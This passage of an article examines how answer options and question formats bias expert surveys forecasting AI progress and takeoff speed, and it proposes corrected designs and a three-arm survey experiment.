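If she expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it occurs and 10% to see it when it doesn't, an answer of 23% corresponds to a *p* of about 16%. The share equals her probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, or if the two kinds of error balance. Even if she were certain that AI would end up halfway between the moderate and rapid scenarios, she might predict that the panel would split evenly between them.

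The institute asked this roundabout question so that it could score forecasts and reward accurate ones. Nobody can objectively measure which scenario has come true, but it is easy to count the panelists who choose each one in 2030. However, some respondents may have overlooked the difference and entered their own probabilities for the scenarios, so the published average could combine two kinds of answer.

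The institute asked for a probability more clearly in its survey of April and May 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts' median was 80%. The question still depends on the panel's opinion, but respondents can't mistake the size of a majority for its likelihood. Panelists then gave a year, assuming it would happen, and the experts' median was 2050. Asking separately whether and when it will happen lets people express doubt that they couldn't express if asked only for a year.

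### How much the list could have changed the result

The linear model allows a rough test of how sensitive the scenario results are to partition dependence. With three options, the belief is the reported figure minus (1 − *w*)/3, all divided by *w*. For the rapid scenario and *w* = 0.7, that is (23% − 10%)/0.7, or about 19%. The table gives the results for all three scenarios and for a weaker and a stronger effect:

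| Scenario | Reported | *w* = 0.83 | *w* = 0.7 | *w* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 28% | 27% | 26% | 23% |
| Moderate | 49% | 52% | 56% | 65% |
| Rapid | 23% | 21% | 19% | 13% |

These are sensitivity tests, not corrected results, because nobody has estimated *w* for this panel and the model describes probabilities, whereas the question was about shares. They suggest that partition dependence of a plausible size would change the figure for rapid progress by only a few points. The effect would be larger if the panel also erred 10% of the time, as in the example. Removing the pull towards equal numbers would then reduce an answer of 23% to a predicted share of 19%, which would correspond to a probability of about 11%.

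The same model gives a rough estimate of the effect of Bouchard's extra scenario. Suppose *w* is 0.7, and the institute adds a stagnation scenario below the slow one without changing anyone's beliefs. With two of the four options now describing slow progress or less, the share for that range would rise from 28% to 33%, and the share for rapid progress would fall from 23% to 20.5%. The change would be noticeable, but hardly enough to turn optimists into sceptics. It could be much larger if respondents also took the new list as a hint about what is typical, which the linear model leaves out.

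Without knowing how the answer options influenced experts, one cannot tell whether to correct the moderate scenario's 49% up or down. It is too low if experts leaned towards equal shares and too high if they were drawn to the middle option. Both effects could also be present and nearly cancel out.

The fairly even split between slow and rapid progress also does not prove that the list biased anyone. Progress over five years is hard to predict, and a well-informed person could consider both ends about equally likely. The averages could also come from experts who disagree. If 28% of them were certain of slow progress, 49% of moderate progress and 23% of rapid progress, the averages would be exactly the same, even though no one had divided their probability among the options. Individual replies would be better evidence. A cluster of people who answered 33%, 33% and 34% would point to the ignorance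 prior, especially if they had given more decided answers elsewhere.

Murphy says that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the institute will share the results. A test of this question would need to give part of the panel a different list of answer options, because comparing the question with other questions has the same problem as the AI Impacts comparison at five years.

#### A scale with more room at the bottom

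Murphy recommends another LEAP question to readers who want the full range of possibilities. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 includes the rise of humans. Panelists estimate the probability that AI will be at each level in 2040. In the spring of 2026, the experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

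That leaves 30% for level 7 or below, so sceptics can record their views in more detail on this scale than with the three scenarios. But the scale measures how important AI will be, and a slow takeoff could still reach level 10. The comparisons are also vague, so respondents who agree about what AI will do may disagree about whether that is more like electricity or agriculture.

The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because these averages follow the same people, a change in the sample can't explain the rise, a possibility AI Impacts can't rule out as easily for its medians. The comparison shows that something other than the scale raised the experts' average, but the scale could still have influenced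 the 8.06 figure.

### Scenarios as assumptions

Researchers have also begun to use progress scenarios as assumptions for other forecasts. A March 2026 survey compared forecasts by academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual medium-term forecast of 2.0%. The experts forecast growth of around 4% under a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

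A growth rate of 4% would be high for the United States, but lower than one would expect if technological progress became ten times faster. The experts may think that companies will need years to adopt the new systems, or that the scenario stops well short of takeoff. Either way, readers can't treat the probability of "rapid progress" in one survey as the probability of the acceleration described in another.

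Using a scenario as an assumption avoids some problems with answer options, because respondents don't have to choose between the descriptions. But the contrast between scenarios could still affect their answers. Someone who has just forecast growth under slow progress may feel she should give a clearly higher number under rapid progress, if only to be consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute took a similar approach to risk in its survey of May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) says that conditional forecasts partly identify the additional risk from rapid progress in the near term. If the contrast exaggerates differences between scenarios, it will also exaggerate estimates of that additional risk.

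### Questions about automated AI research

Takeoff may depend above all on what happens when AI does most of the research on AI, and two recent surveys cover this. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted the LEAP survey of November and December 2025 to it. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that some experts believe AI's contribution to its own development will lead to an explosion of capabilities. The questions it reports address this indirectly, through programming tests, hiring, company values and data centre construction.

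One of these questions is when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees will each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The question has no scenarios to choose from and anybody can check the outcome, but it is only loosely connected with takeoff speed. Three tiny companies could become that valuable during a stock market bubble, and AI research could become much faster inside companies with thousands of employees.

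Forecasts can be badly wrong even without a list of options, and better options can't correct a mistaken view of how fast AI is improving. On another question, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected, although the test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

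The evaluator METR and the institute took a more direct approach together. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The survey centres on a threefold acceleration of AI progress. METR defines this acceleration through the growth of effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. Respondents also forecast signs of upheaval in the wider world, such as an unprecedented rise or fall in global energy consumption and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19.

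The definition solves much of the problem in Cotra's worked example, where one situation could justify answers of 2, 3 or 10, because it applies the factor of three to the combined effect of computing power and algorithms, not to researchers' labour. On that reading, the doubling METR later estimated at Anthropic would fall short of the threshold.

A single threshold can hide differences between experts. With a threshold of three, an expert who expects progress to become 2.8 times faster and one who expects no acceleration could both give a low probability, while a threshold of two would separate them clearly. Respondents may also assume that the researchers consider a factor of three realistic, as they may with the factor of ten in the AI Impacts questions. With 18 respondents, the pilot was too small to test this by giving half of them a different threshold.

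## Question designs that reduce the effect

Takeoff surveys could avoid some of these problems by letting experts type a number before they see any list of options. They could also keep the list but place its boundaries more carefully, or vary it between respondents and correct the answers afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested any of these designs on a takeoff question, and each has a drawback.

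### An open number before any list

An open question gives respondents an empty box instead of a range, a middle option or bins. If the survey also needs a list of options, the list should go on a later page, because people often repeat numbers they have just seen. Many respondents did this after using payment cards, which list amounts to choose from.

Removing the list doesn't remove every effect of the format. People tend to enter whole numbers in a box labelled "years", so an expert who expects nine months may type 1, which is a third too long. The unit can also influence the answer, because "how many months?" suggests a shorter takeoff than "how many years?". Respondents could choose the unit from a menu, but a menu running from days to decades is itself a short list of options.

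Typing errors can be much larger. A missing decimal point turns 1.5 years into 15, and some people type a calendar year instead of a duration. The survey can catch many of these mistakes by repeating the answer in another form, such as "If HLMI arrived in January 2040, AI would become vastly superhuman in October 2040." Most of the errors that remain will affect the median much less than the mean.

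Some people also find an open-ended question harder to answer. German households skipped the inflation question twice as often when it had no bins. And a single number doesn't show how uncertain the respondent is.

### The quantile format

In the fixed-probabilities format, also called the quantile format, respondents type in the durations themselves, so the survey prints none that could suggest a range.

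The largest recent comparison of the quantile and probability formats is *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a 2024 conference poster by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues. (This is not the Zhu who proposed the mental-sampling model.) The 1,147 participants, recruited online, made forecasts in five surveys. One question asked for the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble at the end of May 2024. In the quantile format, people typed values for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five bins, from "less than 80" to "95 or more".

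| Measure of reliability | Probability format | Quantile format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between accuracy scores on different questions (Cronbach's α), first survey | 0.06–0.50 | 0.54–0.71 |
| The same, fifth survey | 0.11–0.56 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Variation in that accuracy explained by the three surveys in between | 17% | 66% |

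The quantile format was clearly better at separating good forecasters from poor ones. That is useful for a panel such as LEAP, which scores its members, but it doesn't show that quantile forecasts are less biased. A format that shifted everyone's forecasts by the same amount could still rank people reliably. Some of the advantage seems to come from the scoring. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, scores from the probability format fell in a narrow range when the outcome was unsurprising. When the outcome was surprising, the only forecasters with perfect scores were poor ones who had been lucky with an extreme answer.

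The format also confused some people. Their five numbers should have risen from the 5% value to the 95% value, but some people entered them in reverse order, and others entered numbers that rose and then fell like a bell curve. The preprint of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that errors and signs of poor comprehension were more common in this format. AI researchers would probably make fewer such mistakes. Software can block numbers in the wrong order, but it can't check whether someone has understood the question.

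Older comparisons reached different conclusions about which format is more accurate. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for asking for probabilities at fixed values over asking for values at fixed probabilities. Fixing the values produced fewer answers in the wrong order and was a little faster, and most participants preferred it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two other comparisons that reached opposite conclusions. One of them checked the forecasts against 345 historical data points and favoured fixed intervals.

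#### Formats tested against a known answer

Researchers usually can't know what a respondent really believes, so Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmueller (2021), in *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys*, tried to create the belief themselves. In their experiments, they showed each of about 3,600 online workers 100 imaginary election results, for half a second each. The results came from a known distribution that was either symmetric or skewed, with a small or large spread. Each person then described the distribution in one of five formats. The table shows how far the average answers were from the truth, added up over the four distributions. A distance of 0 means a perfect match.

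| Format | What respondents gave | Distance from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | The most likely, lowest and highest values, then probabilities for the two extremes | 0.28 |
| Quantile | The median and the two quartiles, followed by a check | 0.65 |
| Balls in bins | 100 balls distributed among bins on the screen | 0.91 |
| Fixed values, far apart | The most likely value and the probabilities of a result below 40% and above 60% | 1.31 |
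| Fixed values, close together | The same for 45% and 55% | 1.48 |

The two formats that printed values in the question did worst and made people look too uncertain, as one would expect if respondents leaned towards equal probabilities. The quantile format did best on both symmetric distributions, but the hybrid format was clearly better on the skewed ones. Beliefs about takeoff are probably skewed, since a takeoff can last decades longer than expected but can't have a negative duration, so the hybrid format is worth testing too.

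Part of the quantile format's success comes from its built-in check. After typing the median and quartiles, people saw the four ranges these created and said whether a result was equally likely to fall in each. If not, they could change their numbers. For the two distributions with a large spread, the check cut the distance from 0.98 to 0.47 for the skewed one and from 0.07 to 0.04 for the symmetric one.

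These workers had just seen 100 examples, which no takeoff expert has. But Leemann and colleagues also asked 500 people to forecast Donald Trump's share of the popular vote in 2020. The standard deviation of the average forecast was 5.4 percentage points in the hybrid format, 7.5 in the quantile format, and 17.9 when the fixed values were far apart. Nobody knows which figure was right, but the uncertainty about an American presidential vote share is very unlikely to be as large as 17.9 points. The quantile format took a median of 200 seconds, about 50 more than the fixed values, which is a lot for a survey as short as the one by AI Impacts.

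#### What formal protocols add

In formal protocols for interviewing experts, interviewers train each expert, ask the questions, fit a distribution to her answers, and then show her the result so that she can correct it. This takes too long for a survey of thousands of researchers, but a shorter version of the last step helped in the election experiment.

Protocols can also correct intervals that are too narrow, which may be the main weakness of the quantile format. A project report reproduced by Grantome, a database of research grants, notes that an expert's 90% intervals may contain the true value only half the time. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, asked questions with known answers, measured how much wider the intervals had to be to contain the true value as often as they should, and applied the same adjustment to the other intervals. They tested this on expert estimates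 of how well buildings retain heat, and the correction also improved calibration on estimates they hadn't used to derive it. The upper and lower limits usually needed quite different adjustments.

A takeoff survey could include a few questions about past AI benchmarks to measure each expert's overconfidence and correct their takeoff estimates for it. But experts may be more or less overconfident about takeoff than about benchmarks, and there are no past takeoffs to test whether the correction carries over.

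### Placing the boundaries of bins

Some surveys need bins because respondents find them easier or because earlier rounds used them. For takeoff, each boundary should be roughly the same multiple of the one before it, and the first and last bins should be open-ended. For example, boundaries at one week, one month, five months, two years, ten years and 50 years are roughly a factor of five apart and make seven bins. Experts who expect three days, nine months and four years would each choose a different bin.

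This solves the recording problem but doesn't remove the pull towards equal probabilities. Four of the seven bins lie below two years, so someone with no opinion would assign a 57% chance to a takeoff of under two years. In the linear model with *w* = 0.83, an expert who believes the chance is 20% would report 26%. Using fewer short bins would reduce that pull but also hide differences between experts who expect a fast takeoff.

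Designers could instead base the boundaries on earlier answers. They would ask perhaps 50 experts an open question, average the resulting distributions, and choose boundaries that give each of five bins 20% of the averaged probability. Equal probabilities would then match average opinion, so the linear model predicts no shift in the average answer. Individual answers would still move towards equal probabilities. An expert who believes one bin has a 60% chance would report 53%, so the survey would understate how much experts disagree. The boundaries could also be awkward numbers such as 1.4 years, and they would need updating whenever opinion changed.

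Another design gives each expert her own bins. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes methods that first ask for a lower bound, an upper bound and either a most likely value or a median, then build the intervals around those answers. The intervals therefore can't suggest a range she hasn't already named. However, if her first numbers were careless, she will see them again in every later question.

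### Random lists and corrected answers

If no list is neutral, a survey can use several and assign them at random. The gap between groups then shows how much the list matters. Three lists are much better than two, because researchers can also use them to test the linear model. On a graph of reported probability against the outcome's share of the bins, the group averages should form a straight line with a slope of 1 − *w*. In the American inflation survey, the average for the list with nine of its ten bins for deflation was far off that line. However, each list gets fewer respondents, and the correction applies only to group averages.

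Correcting an individual's answers requires asking the same person about overlapping ranges. Clemen and Ulu's method in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* relies on the linear model, in which each answer to a yes-or-no question includes the same constant, (1 − *w*)/2, from the pull towards 50%. This constant keeps the answers from adding up correctly. Subtracting one answer from another removes it, so the differences do add up.

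For takeoff, a correction based on this property could work as follows. Suppose an expert's beliefs are those in the second column and *w* is 0.7. The survey asks about each range separately, then about ranges merged with a neighbour.

| Range | Belief | Answer for this range | Answer for the merged range | Merged answer minus neighbour's | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 year | 20% | 29% | 50% (under 5 years) | 50 − 36 = 14 | 20% |
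| 1–5 years | 30% | 36% | 50% (under 5 years) | 50 − 29 = 21 | 30% |
| 5–20 years | 30% | 36% | 57% (1–20 years) | 57 − 36 = 21 | 30% |
| Over 20 years or never | 20% | 29% | 50% (over 5 years or never) | 50 − 36 = 14 | 20% |

Her four direct answers add up to 130%. The differences add up to 70, and dividing each by 70 recovers her beliefs exactly. The analyst doesn't need to know *w* beforehand, because it can be calculated from the total. Rounding causes only limited error here. If she rounds every answer to the nearest ten, the corrected figures are 17%, 33%, 33% and 17%.

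Clemen and Ulu call their own evidence for the method preliminary, and real respondents may not answer in the way it requires. A careful expert who has said 29% for under one year and 36% for one to five years may simply add them and answer 65% for under five years. If she does this throughout, the differences add up to 130%, and the correction gives 22% and 28% instead of 20% and 30%. The analyst could at least tell from the total that something had gone wrong.

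The Johns Hopkins researchers call this habit logical carryover, and they also found a simpler one, in which people give a number close to their last answer. They surveyed students and, on the web, members of the public, and found both carryover and partition dependence in most people. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* reports that the order of the questions and whether they share a screen affect the size of the bias, but that no arrangement eliminated it.

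Suleymanov offers a correction that needs only the separate ranges. It converts each yes-or-no answer into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and raises them to the power 1/λ. The analyst then chooses λ so that the resulting probabilities add up to 100%. For the expert in the table, λ is 0.66 and the corrected beliefs are 20.5% and 29.5%, almost the same as before.

The two methods differ greatly for unlikely events. If the same expert had given a range only 5%, the linear model with *w* = 0.7 would correct this to an impossible −14%, while Suleymanov's model with λ = 0.66 would correct it to about 1%. Suleymanov's model also has a practical advantage for this kind of survey, because one λ fitted all 11 yes-or-no questions about coin tosses nearly as well as possible, which was not true of the longer lists. The beliefs it recovered for the Berkeley students were close to the true probabilities, except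 that students overestimated the probability of five heads in ten tosses and of the most extreme results. People make these errors for other reasons, so a correction for bins should leave them in place.

Either correction makes a survey longer and its results harder to explain. It seems best to publish the corrected figures beside the original ones to test whether the conclusions depend on the list of answer options.

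### The ends of the scale

When a question offers scenarios, its lowest option should mean no change, as critics of LEAP's scenarios suggested. The option has to specify what stays the same, because AI's abilities would change a lot even if they kept improving at the current pace. In a question about how much technological progress speeds up after HLMI, "no faster than in the year before HLMI" would be a clear lowest option.

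The evidence for this remedy is indirect, and adding an option also shifts some probability to it. On a list of five, with *w* = 0.83, even someone who considers stagnation impossible would give it 3.4%. A designer who adds a very low option should also check that the top of the scale leaves enough room, or the survey will replace one bias with another.

For very small probabilities, such as the chance of a one-week takeoff, a survey that asks for answers as "1 in X" should show examples from the whole scale, with about as many common events as rare ones. Coin tosses work well because they don't bring disasters to mind. The chance of getting only heads is 1 in 2 for one toss, 1 in 8 for three, about 1 in 1,000 for ten and about 1 in a million for 20. Showing half the respondents a list that stops at ten tosses would test whether the examples influence the answers. The Forecasting Research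 Institute's experience with its shorter list suggests they will.

The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* mentions another approach, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as death by lightning. A commenter there proposed asking first for the order of magnitude (for example, whether the chance lies between 10% and 1% or between 1% and 0.1%) and then for a more exact figure. That would help people who find small percentages meaningless. But the orders of magnitude are bins too, and a respondent with no opinion might well choose the middle one. If there are seven bins, running from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10 million, the middle one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

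### A draft takeoff question

The following draft combines open answers in the quantile format with a separate question about whether takeoff will happen at all.

In one possible design, experts give their own durations instead of choosing from preset options. They first assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI begins on the first day when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. AI becomes *vastly superhuman* on the first day when its best work in every field of science and engineering surpasses the best human work by more than the best human work surpasses that of a typical professional. Lower cost or greater speed alone doesn't count. Experts give the probability that AI will never become vastly superhuman. Then, assuming that it will, they estimate how much time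 will pass between the two events, choosing days, weeks, months or years as the unit. They give three durations: one they think is as likely to be too short as too long, one with a 10% chance that the change will take less time, and one with a 90% chance that it will take less time.

Unlike the AI Impacts version, this end event excludes machines that are merely cheaper. The draft also leaves out professions such as cashier, where work of vastly superhuman quality is hard to imagine, and avoids figures such as "ten times faster" or "a decade's research in a month", which could serve as anchors. However, the wording is somewhat vague, because experts may disagree about how far the best scientists surpass typical ones. The answers also wouldn't be comparable with earlier AI Impacts results, so researchers who want to continue that time series should still ask some respondents the old question.

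After the four answers, a consistency check would display what they imply. Suppose an expert typed 20%, three years, four months and 27 years. The survey could reply:

> You see an 80% chance that AI becomes vastly superhuman. If it does, you think it is equally likely to take more or less than three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 27 years. Your overall chance of it happening within three years of HLMI is therefore 40%. Would you like to change any of your answers?

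The software should first reject durations in the wrong order, which would catch the reversed and bell-shaped answers seen in the online experiment. Its error message has to be neutral, because suggesting that a short takeoff is surprising would add a new bias. Researchers should store both the original and revised answers so that readers can see whether the check shifted them in one direction.

Separating "never" from the duration also changes how analysts must calculate the median. If *n* is the probability of never and *G*(*t*) is the probability of takeoff within *t* years if it happens at all, the overall probability is:

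*F*(*t*) = (1 − *n*) × *G*(*t*)

For this expert, *F* reaches 50% when *G* reaches 62.5%. On the log-normal curve that exactly fits her three durations, that happens after about 5.2 years, not three. If she had given "never" a probability above 50%, she would have no overall median at all. Publishing only the three-year figure would make her seem to expect a faster takeoff than she does.

The draft's question about "never" is a yes-or-no question, so it may pull small probabilities towards 50%. Respondents may also anchor their second and third durations on the first. Asking half of them for the 10% and 90% values before the median would show how much the order matters. Before using the question, researchers should have some experts talk aloud while answering it, as AI Impacts did with its own questions.

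### An experiment with three formats

A fairly ordinary survey experiment could largely settle whether answer options change experts' takeoff estimates. Hora, Hora and Dodd (1992), in *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables*, already compared two formats among working scientists and engineers taking part in a formal elicitation.

All participants would read the definitions in the draft and give the probability that AI will never become vastly superhuman. Because they answer this before they see different formats, the three groups should give similar answers, which provides a check on the randomisation. The survey would then assign each expert to one of three arms. One arm types the three durations from the draft. The other two divide 100% among these bins:

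| Short-range bins | Long-range bins |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1 week | Under 2 years |
| 1 week to 1 month | 2–10 years |
| 1–6 months | 10–20 years |
| 6 months to 2 years | 20–40 years |
| 2–10 years | 40–80 years |
| More than 10 years | More than 80 years |

Both lists have boundaries at two and ten years, so analysts can compare the arms without assuming a curve. The main outcome would be the average probability experts give to a takeoff in under two years. The short-range list has four of its six bins below two years, and the long-range list has one. If the linear model holds with *w* = 0.83, the value from the inflation surveys, the averages should differ by 0.17 × 3/6, or 8.5 percentage points. If experts believe the chance is 20%, they would report about 28% with the short-range bins and 19% with the long-range ones.

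The number of people needed in each arm (*N*) follows from a standard formula:

*N* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest difference the experiment should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if it exists. If σ is 25 points and δ is 8, *N* is about 153, which means roughly 460 people in all.

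The standard deviation of 25 is a guess. It already assumes wide disagreement, since answers spread evenly from 0 to 100% would have a standard deviation of 29, but a value of 30 would raise the requirement to about 221 people per arm. Detecting a difference of 4 points instead of 8 would take four times as many people. The figure of 153 per arm also assumes that researchers name one main comparison in advance, which should be between the two lists. Giving all three comparisons equal status and correcting for testing three times would require about 205 per arm.

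AI Impacts could run this experiment without recruiting anyone new. About 300 people answered each of its takeoff questions in 2023, enough for three arms of 100, which could detect differences of about 10 points. Two arms of 150 would come close to the target but would have to leave out the open question. In the same survey, 1,321 people answered the general question about extinction. A takeoff question with that many respondents would have 440 in each of three arms and could detect differences of about 5 points. An experiment with LEAP's 339 experts could detect differences of about 9 points, but many of them have already seen the panel's other scenarios.

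The experiment would need more people to explain an effect than to find one. If knowing that a computer chose the bins completely removed an 8-point difference, detecting that change would take about 1,225 people across the two lists, half of them with that information.

#### Reporting the results by arm

For each arm, the published results should show how many experts started and finished the question, the mean and median probability for takeoff in under two and under ten years, and how widely the answers varied. Completion rates matter because more people may abandon the open question. If the least certain experts drop out, the remaining group will appear more confident even if no individual's beliefs have changed.

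For the open arm, researchers would have to fit a curve to each person's three durations to get a probability for two years. They should say which curve they used and repeat the calculation with another. Reporting the share of experts whose median is under two years would also help, because it requires no curve in any arm. With 153 people per arm, researchers could detect a rise in that share from 20% to 34%. Many people will type exactly two years, so researchers should decide beforehand how to count those answers.

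The difference between the lists needs a confidence interval, especially if it is small. With 153 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25, the 95% interval extends about 5.6 points on either side of the observed difference. An observed difference of zero would still be compatible with a true difference of 5 points, so it would not justify reporting that answer options have no effect.

It would also be a mistake to treat the average of the two lists as neutral. On average, 2.5 of their six bins are below two years, so in the linear model the combined figure would still lean towards 42%. If journalists or policymakers need a single number, the open arm's result is the most defensible, provided that the same sentence gives the results from both lists. This need not be much longer than the usual headline. For example, they could write "experts gave a fast takeoff a 23% chance, or between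 19% and 28% depending on the answer options".
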